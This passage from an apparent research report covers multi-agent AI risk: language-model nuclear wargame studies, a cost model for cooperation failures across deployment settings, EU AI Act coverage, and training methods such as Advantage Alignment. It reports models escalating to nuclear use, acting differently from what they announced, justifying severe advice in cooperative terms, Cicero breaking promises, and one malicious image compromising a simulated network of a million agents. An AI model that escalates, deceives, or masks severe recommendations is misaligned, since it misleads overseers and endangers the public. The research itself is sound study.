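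AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to make decisions in a nuclear crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that faster analysis of sensor data could give them longer to decide, but that a model might also report attacks that aren't happening. Slovic and Lin (2026) worry in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI will speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

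Prosocial advisers would help in this game. If A's agent weighted both states' payoffs equally, it would recommend holding back until p reached 83%. This agrees with Peysakhovich and Lerer's proof that prosocial players find it easier to coordinate in a Stag Hunt. But few governments would keep an adviser that told them to hold back when it estimated an 80% chance of attack.

### Simulated crises between models

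*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test, in which eight agents each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. All eight agents used the same model in each run, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting scenarios.

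All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They got into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some generated justifications for this based on the need to deter others or strike first.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that a few extra words in the prompt can reduce escalation. They reran the peaceful opening with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told each agent to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear strikes disappeared. Making the model's choices less random reduced the score by up to 48%.

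Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that, especially since its countries still escalated over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so we don't know whether the extra restraint hindered them.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

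At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to a threat of all-out nuclear attack. The table shows how each model behaved and how often it beat the other two.

| Model | Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
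| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced and used nuclear weapons in only 17% of games. The other models could safely push further, and they did, beating it every time. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Its losses without a deadline are what one would expect from unconditional cooperation with exploiters. The change under a deadline shows that a model can seem peaceful in one test and behave quite differently when it is about to lose.

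Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Nuclear threats usually failed, as the opponent stepped back only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

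These random accidents occurred in 86% of the games and only ever made things worse, so the design favoured escalation. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Most combinations of players and scenario were played only once, so a few unusual games could change the percentages a lot.

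Payne also had models play against themselves, which matters because two rival governments might take advice from the same model. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. A game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. Sharing a model could therefore ease a crisis or make it worse, depending on the model.

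### Do the prompts cause the escalation?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results from their own wargame but didn't get them. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute, and the models could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The models avoided war both in the original version and after Red got new battlefield nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals in the game rather than the models' dispositions, though they ran each version only a few times.

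*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has far more data but a much simpler test. Eight models chose between five responses to a crisis, with no opponent and no game to win. They chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The researchers work for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the US military.

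Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, about 46% of games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because the models in Payne's games had an opponent and were trying to win.

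*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that models instructed to win can launch a nuclear strike even when they don't need one to win. Nine models advised a country that could destroy an opponent with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. In a version where the country was certain to win without a strike, GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral terms such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17.

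Touchent deliberately designed the game so that launching was the winning move. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how a model would advise a real government, but they are consistent with Cobben and colleagues' finding that models which reason about everyone's welfare reach better outcomes.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give another reason to expect escalation in such games. Models learn about nuclear strategy from published texts, which are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie add that these games produce data about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

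That is a good objection to using the games to predict wars between human leaders, but it is much weaker if we want to know how an AI adviser would behave, because the model is then what we want to study. The point about goals is not very reassuring either, because a government in a crisis is likely to give its adviser both a goal and a deadline.

Not all simulations end in disaster. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes runs in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

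### Are models more aggressive than people?

Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2024, when they had 214 national security experts and several language models play the same war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and the game had no nuclear options.

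*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four simulations. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about as often as random guessing would match, since each decision had three to six options.

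Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated moderately compared with Gemini and Claude, which showed some of the sharpest increases. However, the models mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, so an official who read only the explanations might not notice how severe the recommendations had become.

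The students faced no real danger, so real leaders might be more cautious. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was about one in three. The Soviet Union then withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Both were concessions, which no model made in Payne's games. But one crisis that ended well is poor evidence of how leaders usually behave, partly because a crisis that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

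### What governments use AI for

Armed forces are already using language models for planning, though much of the detail is secret. Rivera and colleagues cite reports that the US Department of Defense was testing five models for military planning in July 2023. In March 2025, the department gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system in which AI agents help commanders plan operations, with the first users in the Pacific and Europe. That July, it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Elbaum and Panter wrote that month that the US government was already using language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. In December 2026, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* described governments as rapidly adopting AI at scale, though Scale AI profits from that adoption.

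Politicians also use ordinary chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had elected a chatbot.

The best reason to doubt that the simulations predict real wars is that the agents in them act alone, while real advisers have officials above them who decide whether to go to war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

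The protection this gives depends on how carefully the officials check the advice. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed this and said its analysts examined targets independently. Lavender was not a language model, but people under pressure could also accept a language model's advice with little checking.

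Officials may also find it hard to tell what a model advises, because its answer can change when they repeat a question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and for crisis questions the five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who already wants to make the threat and asks three times has a 49% chance of getting that advice at least once.

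The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Still, an American official who tested a model only as an adviser to the United States would underestimate how often it might advise an adversary to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

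Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame played by language models should inform policy unless it has a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may also act as referee, as in Rivera's game, where a model described the results of each day's actions. If the referee tends to describe events as escalating, even careful players will respond to a crisis that its descriptions have made worse.

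### Can AI help opponents reach agreement?

AI has done well at helping citizens find common ground. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine with over 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups discussed divisive questions, such as immigration, in four steps:

1. Each person wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
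3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose a winner by combining the rankings.
4. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so skilled ones might have done better.

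Smaller changes can help too. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding wording for messages during online arguments about gun control. People whose opponents used the assistant found the conversation better, and the suggestions didn't change anyone's position on guns.

There is also some evidence that considerate agents negotiate well. In 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents, which asked questions and expressed gratitude, reached more deals, though dominant agents claimed a larger share of the value in the deals they reached. A principal who cared only about their share of a single deal might therefore still prefer a dominant agent.

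Rival states are a harder case because they may gain from deceiving each other. The closest well-known test involved Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries negotiate alliances and fight over Europe. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta had trained it to send honest messages, but it could change its plans later, and other researchers have since documented games in which it broke promises. An agent that is good at reaching agreements can therefore still break them.

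A mediator avoids this problem only if it is neutral. Tessler's system was designed to satisfy the whole group. A party or government running a similar system could adjust it to favour statements that suited its own interests, and participants would struggle to notice.

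## Which deployment settings make failures of cooperation most costly?

A pricing agent might overcharge a million buyers by a dollar each. An agent that advises a government might give sound advice for years and then help start a war. To compare such different settings, we need to know how often agents deal with each other, how often those dealings go wrong, and how much harm each failure does before somebody stops it.

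### Eight factors

The average yearly loss to third parties in a setting is roughly

n × p × L × s × (1 − r)

where:

- n is the number of dealings between agents in a year
- p is the chance that a dealing goes wrong
- L is the total loss when it does
- s is the share of that loss that falls on third parties
- r is the share of their loss that somebody later puts right, for example with a refund

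Suppose agents set the prices of 100 million purchases a year, collusion adds $2 to one purchase in ten, and no buyer gets a refund. Buyers lose $20 million a year. Suppose agents elsewhere make one decision a year that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing outsiders $20 billion. The average loss is also $20 million a year, although in most years outsiders lose nothing.

The other three factors are how fast a failure spreads, whether anyone can detect it, and whether the people affected can leave. Together they determine how long the failure lasts, and a slow failure can cost more than a fast one. For example, a billing fault that loses $10,000 a day costs $7.3 million if nobody notices for two years, compared with $5 million for a trading fault that loses $1 million a minute until somebody stops it after five minutes.

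Speed therefore matters only relative to how quickly people can respond. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change a model within days, while organisations take months to change their routines and legislators often take years to change the law. They also describe how detection could get worse over time. In their example, junior radiologists learn from scans an AI system has already marked, and senior ones lose practice, so doctors gradually stop catching the errors the system misses.

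Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make failures among agents more likely or more serious. Some, such as private information and the inability to make believable promises, mainly raise the probability of failure. Others, such as feedback loops and the way agents are connected, mainly affect how far a failure spreads.

### How failures spread through linked systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where the parts affect each other in unforeseen ways and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. The flash crash of 2010 fits this description. Medical billing also has many unforeseen effects, but months can pass between a bill and an appeal, which leaves time to intervene.

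Other researchers have objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control also have tightly linked parts, yet have very few accidents. Their operators rely on constant training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small errors. So tight links probably don't make accidents inevitable, but those operators had decades to learn, while firms that deploy AI agents have had a few years at most.

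Language models add some new ways for failures to spread. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gu and others in which one malicious image could take over a simulated network of up to a million agents, because each compromised agent passed the attack on in ordinary conversation. The number of steps needed to take over the network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled every minute, the attack would reach a million agents in 20 minutes.

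Errors can also build up without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss was only about 6% per step, so a test of a single rewrite would have shown little damage. GPT-3.5 is very old and newer models would surely lose less, but small losses still compound over a long enough chain.

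### When a thousand agents share one fault

Suppose 1,000 agents each fail 1% of the time. On average, 10 are failing at any moment, whether or not their failures are independent. If the failures are independent, more than 20 agents fail together less than 0.2% of the time, and 30 or more fail together less than one time in a million. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all 1,000 agents fail together 1% of the time and none fail the rest of the time.

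If people can take over from 50 of 1,000 agents at once, they can nearly always cover independent failures. But if a shared fault makes all 1,000 fail together 1% of the time, people can't cover 950 of them during those failures. Averaged over all the time the agents run, that is 9.5 uncovered agents.

Agents can all fail at once even when only a small share of their failures have a common cause. If each of 1,000 agents fails 1% of the time, and one-tenth of those failures come from a shared fault while the rest are independent, all 1,000 will fail together about 0.1% of the time, or roughly nine hours a year.

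Using several models makes breakdowns smaller but more frequent, and it mainly helps operators who can cover for the loss of any one model. Say the 1,000 agents run on four models, 250 on each, and each model has its own fault 1% of the time. At least one group of 250 is down about 4% of the time. Compared with using a single model, the average number of agents left uncovered falls only from 9.5 to 8 if the operator has cover for 50, but from 7.5 to about 0.15 with cover for 250. These figures assume that the four faults are independent, which they may not be, because, as Hammond and colleagues note, developers train their models on much of the same data.

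The closest real example is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which didn't involve AI agents. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some customers needed days to recover.

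Reliance on one model can do harm even when the model works as intended. In 2021, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one available to each firm alone. When employers judge applicants separately, for example, a good candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects may still get a job with another.

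Making agents more prosocial would do little about these problems, because agents with the same fault would still all fail at once.

### Seven settings compared

The table applies the eight factors to seven settings. Entries marked M were measured in real dealings, those marked S come from a simulation or controlled experiment, and those marked J are judgements.

| Factor | Retail pricing | Consumer bargaining | Financial trading | Medical billing | Allocation of scarce care | Election campaigning | Military crisis advice |
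|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often agents interact** | Constantly (J) | Rarely so far (J) | Constantly (M) | Often (J) | Rarely (J) | Often near elections (J) | Very rarely (J) |
| **Chance of failure** | High (S) | Moderate (S) | Low (J) | Moderate (J) | Moderate (J) | Moderate (S) | High in games (S) |
| **Loss per failure** | Small (M) | Small (S) | Very large (M) | Moderate (J) | Years of life (J) | Small per voter (S) | Up to millions of lives (J) |
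| **Share falling on third parties** | Nearly all (J) | Small (J) | Some (J) | Most (J) | Nearly all (J) | Most (J) | Nearly all (J) |
| **Speed of spread** | Days or weeks (J) | One deal at a time (J) | Seconds (M) | Months or years (M) | Days (J) | Days or weeks (J) | Minutes to days (J) |
| **Detection** | Hard (S) | Hard (S) | Easy (M) | Needs an audit (M) | Needs an audit (J) | Hard in private chats (J) | Easy, but too late (J) |
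| **Can anyone reverse it?** | Rarely (J) | Often, by refund (J) | Partly (M) | Partly (M) | No (J) | Rarely (J) | No (J) |
| **Can those affected leave?** | Only to a cheaper rival (J) | Yes (J) | Partly (J) | Barely (J) | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) |

Of the 56 entries, 39 are judgements. The nine measured entries all concern pricing, trading or billing, so the evidence is weakest for scarce medical care and military crises, where a failure could kill people.

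Some of the measurements are also less direct than they seem. The trading entries come mainly from the 2010 crash, when the software followed fixed rules. The billing entries describe a rise in coding that AI may only partly explain. For retail pricing, Hammond and colleagues cite an early estimate from the study of German petrol stations that pricing software raised margins by 9% on average where stations had local competitors. The margin is only part of the pump price, so each driver paid very little extra.

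Failures of cooperation are least costly in consumer bargaining. The person who loses can walk away from a bad offer and usually has an agent too, so most of the loss doesn't fall on third parties. This would change if people had to use an agent to rent a flat or get a loan, and the agents that poorer people could afford were consistently worse.

Allocating scarce medical care is nearly the opposite of retail pricing. Patients can't easily switch waiting lists, and nobody can take back a liver transplanted into the wrong person. But there are few cases, so a ranking by total loss would put scarce care well below retail pricing.

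### Small losses every year or one disaster

Failures of cooperation in pricing, bargaining and billing mostly cause frequent, small losses, while failures in crisis advice could cause a rare, irreversible loss. Failures in trading and campaigning can cause both kinds of loss. How these settings rank depends on how much weight one gives to the worst case.

Let k be the weight someone gives a dollar lost in a disaster relative to a dollar lost in an ordinary year. At k = 1, the total is the average yearly loss. The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars. They assign dollar values to deaths and stolen elections only so that one can add them up.

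| Setting | Loss in an ordinary year | Yearly chance of a disaster | Loss in a disaster | Total at k = 1 | Total at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail pricing | 20 | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Medical billing | 5 | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Scarce care | 2 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Financial trading | 1 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 3 | 21 |
| Election campaigning | 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 | 31 |
| Consumer bargaining | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
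| Military crisis advice | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

Counting only ordinary years puts retail pricing first and crisis advice last. Including disasters at their average cost moves crisis advice up to second. At k = 10, crisis advice ranks first, campaigning and trading pass retail pricing, and medical billing drops to sixth.

There are good reasons to choose a k above 1. Millions of households can each absorb a few dollars of overcharging, but a war may destroy the institutions that people would need to recover from it, and it leaves no second chance to fix the agent. But there is no agreed way to set k, and a high enough value would push any setting with an imaginable disaster to the top of the ranking.

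The chance of a disaster matters at least as much as k, and nobody knows it. If AI advice added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a war, crisis advice would score 100 and come first even at k = 1, but at 1 in 100,000 it would score 1 and tie with consumer bargaining for last place. None of the war games between models narrows this range much.

Ordinary testing can't establish how rarely agents would fail in a nuclear crisis. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure is below 1 in 10,000, one needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A shop can record that many purchases in a few weeks, but there have been far too few nuclear crises to test agents this way. Simulations can provide enough trials, but the results are useful only if the agents behave as they would in a real crisis.

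Frequent losses are easier to measure but may still go uncorrected. A buyer who overpays by $2, for example, has no reason to hire a lawyer. Trivedi and colleagues also warn that bad outcomes can become hard to escape once people have built habits and infrastructure around them. A small loss that continues for 30 years can add up to more than the losses from a half-hour crash.

### Where cooperation between agents matters little

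In some settings, more prosocial agents would hardly change the result.

In isolated tasks, such as translating a letter or checking a proof, an agent has no other agent to exploit. It can still make mistakes, but developers can find those by testing it alone. Trivedi and colleagues, who are very critical of that approach elsewhere, expect it to remain effective in narrow domains.

Failures of cooperation do little harm in contests with good rules. A chess program should try to beat its opponent, and selfish bidding is harmless in some auctions. In one kind, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent whose principal values a painting at $70 can do no better than bid $70, because bidding less risks missing the painting at a price below $70, and bidding more risks paying above $70. If the only other bidder bids $50, the agent gets the painting for $50. Cooperation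 between the bidders would be worse for the seller, since they could agree that one of them will bid nothing, and the other would then get the painting for free. But selfish bidding is harmless only if the rules are good and enforceable, which they aren't if a bidder can hack the auction.

**Agents with one owner and one goal** have no reason to defect on each other. Warehouse robots, for example, all get the same reward when an order leaves on time. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, every level of prosociality then gives the same utility, because an agent's own reward equals its partner's. The robots can still bump into each other, but that is a problem of skill or communication. Such a team still needs concern for third parties, because the owner's goal may harm outsiders, as it did when a team of agents planned predatory loans for a bank.

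An agent can move out of these groups when its surroundings change. A scheduling assistant, for example, works alone until other people's assistants start competing for the same appointments.

### What the EU AI Act treats as high risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products that need an outside safety check, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, and justice and elections. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the duties apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for those built into products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an agent's status depends on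 where people use it rather than how it works.

The list matches the ranking above only in part:

- **Scarce care** is mostly covered. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, counts AI that prioritises emergency patients or rations home-care hours as high-risk.
- **Campaigning** is partly covered. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include chatbots that try to win votes for a candidate. They leave out software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver itself.
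- **Medical billing** is mostly left out. AI that sets health insurance premiums is high-risk, but AI that decides whether to pay a claim is not.
- **Retail pricing, consumer bargaining and share trading** are not on the list.
- **Military advice** falls outside the Act altogether, because the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The setting with the largest possible disaster and the one with the largest ordinary losses are thus both exempt. This may be reasonable, because the Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and competition law already deals with prices. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how legislators and the Commission assessed the risk levels in the abstract, so we shouldn't expect those levels to follow measured losses.

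The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas. Ordinary shop prices and share trading don't seem to fit any of them, so covering these would probably take a new law. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the criteria the Commission must weigh. They resemble most of the eight factors: how widely people use a system, how severe the harm could be, whether a human can override it, whether those affected can opt out, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. None of the criteria covers how a system behaves with other AI systems or whether many systems share a fault.

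Under its draft guidelines, which are not binding, the European Commission would treat several linked agents as one high-risk system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. This is meant to stop providers from escaping the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. A hospital's chain of agents for sorting emergency patients, for example, would count as a single system. But agents from two rival hospitals have no joint purpose, so the rule would probably not combine them, even if the harm came from each exaggerating its patients' needs to beat the other.

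*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes a requirement that high-risk systems be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from "their interaction with natural persons or other systems". The requirement should help with crashes and garbled data, but it is less clear that it covers exploitation, because an agent that exaggerates on its hospital's behalf may be working as intended.

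The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems meant only to improve performance or efficiency, which may leave more agents outside the rules. Thousands of agents that each move a factory's electricity use to the cheapest hour would probably be excluded, though together they could put a sudden load on the grid.

Some rules apply to the underlying models instead. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models should assess large-scale risks, and that it lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the possible sources. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A shop that deploys one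 of those companies' models as a pricing agent would not have them.

European financial law goes further than the AI Act. Since 2018, it has required trading firms to check that their algorithms don't contribute to disorderly markets and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. These rules cover share trading, which isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and they address a program's effect on the market as well as whether it works.

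## Can agents be made prosocial without becoming easy to exploit?

The simplest way to make an agent prosocial is to reward it for the sum of everyone's payoffs instead of its own. This works well in a stag hunt but badly in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two agents get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. An agent that hunts stag alone gets 0, and one that hunts hare gets 3 whatever its partner does. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, a selfish agent expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts stag only when p is above 0.75. An agent rewarded for the sum expects:

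- from stag, 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p
- from hare, 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p

A prosocial agent hunts stag when it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt stag is above 0.375. If it puts that probability at 0.5, it will hunt stag, while a selfish agent with the same belief would hunt hare because its threshold is 0.75. If the prosocial agent keeps hunting stag, a selfish partner that learns from experience will raise its own estimate past 0.75 and hunt stag too.

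Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) introduced the idea of giving this reward to a single agent among selfish learners. With their weight α on the partner's payoff, the threshold in this game is 0.75(1 − α), so any increase in prosociality helps. But they mostly avoid values of α above 0.5, because an agent that cares more about its partner than about itself may choose an action that hurts itself and lowers the total payoff. The agent's position also mattered in their five-player tests, where one prosocial agent could help a lot if it was at the centre of a star, dealing with four partners who dealt only with it.

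An agent rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner does, so a defector gets 5 every round and the agent gets 0. Language models trained on the summed reward had the same weakness in Trust-and-Split. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reports it in small networks that bargained over items. Networks trained on the sum did well with each other, but never learned to retaliate against a partner that took advantage of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, retaliating lowers such an agent's reward for that round from 5 to 2. Any benefit comes later, if the partner learns to behave better, and ordinary training doesn't account for that.

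### Shaping what the partner learns

Opponent shaping puts this later benefit back into the calculation, although the agent still pursues only its own payoff. Foerster and colleagues published the first such method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. At each update, a LOLA agent does three things:

1. It assumes that its partner is a naive learner and works out the partner's next change of policy.
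2. It calculates its own payoff against that changed partner, not the current one.
3. It adjusts its own policy in the direction that raises this payoff.

Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each cooperates half of the time, and the next round has a weight of 0.9. Let r be A's probability of cooperating after B cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after B defects. Cooperating lowers B's payoff by 1.5 now and raises its weighted payoff in the next round by about 3.15r. B therefore learns to defect if r is 0.3, because it gains only 0.95, and to cooperate if r is 0.6, because it gains 1.89. A naive learner in A's position has no reason to raise r, but a LOLA agent does, and LOLA agents learned tit for tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move.

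But LOLA must know or estimate the partner's internal parameters, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The method also assumes that the partner is naive, which is wrong if the partner uses LOLA too.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque and colleagues found a much cheaper way to get a similar effect. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage with:

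own advantage now + β × δ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

Here β sets the weight of the second part. The formula assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own return and picks an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. An agent can therefore influence its partner by changing the returns from the partner's actions. The agent aims to make the partner's recent behaviour rewarding if its own recent results have been good, and unrewarding if they have been bad. The table shows how the added part changes the probability of an action.

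| | Action helps the partner | Action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent rounds went well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Recent rounds went badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose cooperating would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise its partner's by 2, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. If the agent's only past advantage was +1 in the last round, the added part is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. Adding this to the agent's own −1 gives 0.62, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the past advantage was −1, the total is −2.62 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to reciprocate, although nobody programmed it to and it has no concern for its partner.

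In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit for tat. The researchers also proved that the part their method adds to training has no effect on agents already in an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so although the method can steer agents away from it during training, it can't move them out once they are exactly there.

### Results with language models

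Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight separate runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. They lost only the first round to a defector. The table shows average rewards per round in the two splitting games, with the Advantage Alignment agent's reward first.

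| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Two greedy agents get 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split, so the trained agents do much better together and lose very little to a greedy partner. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent responded to a greedy proposal with one of its own, then cooperated again once its partner did.

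The result in the last row is less attractive. The trained agents took more than their share from partners that never retaliate, so they reciprocate only with partners that can defend themselves. Of the three properties that people call prosocial, this training produces the second but not much of the first.

The most useful result for deployment is probably that naive learners trained against these finished agents learned to cooperate with them. A firm can't choose how its rivals train their agents, but it may be able to make cooperation their most profitable strategy.

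Telling an untrained model to play something like tit for tat worked less well than training. The instruction succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the splitting games, where it is harder to tell what counts as defection. When training left out practice against earlier versions of the agent, the agent became greedy in Split No-Comm. Without a steadier way of estimating advantages, it learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split.

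The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, though a developer could find these by testing and discard them. When the researchers tried a different model, Olmo3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model wrote garbled text. Tuning the settings might fix this.

Several of the researchers who invented Advantage Alignment also worked on the language-model study, so an independent replication would be worth having. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt earlier methods for a tournament in 2026, their version of Advantage Alignment did not match the published results, so they left it out. Their version may have been at fault.

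### The same skill can be used for extortion

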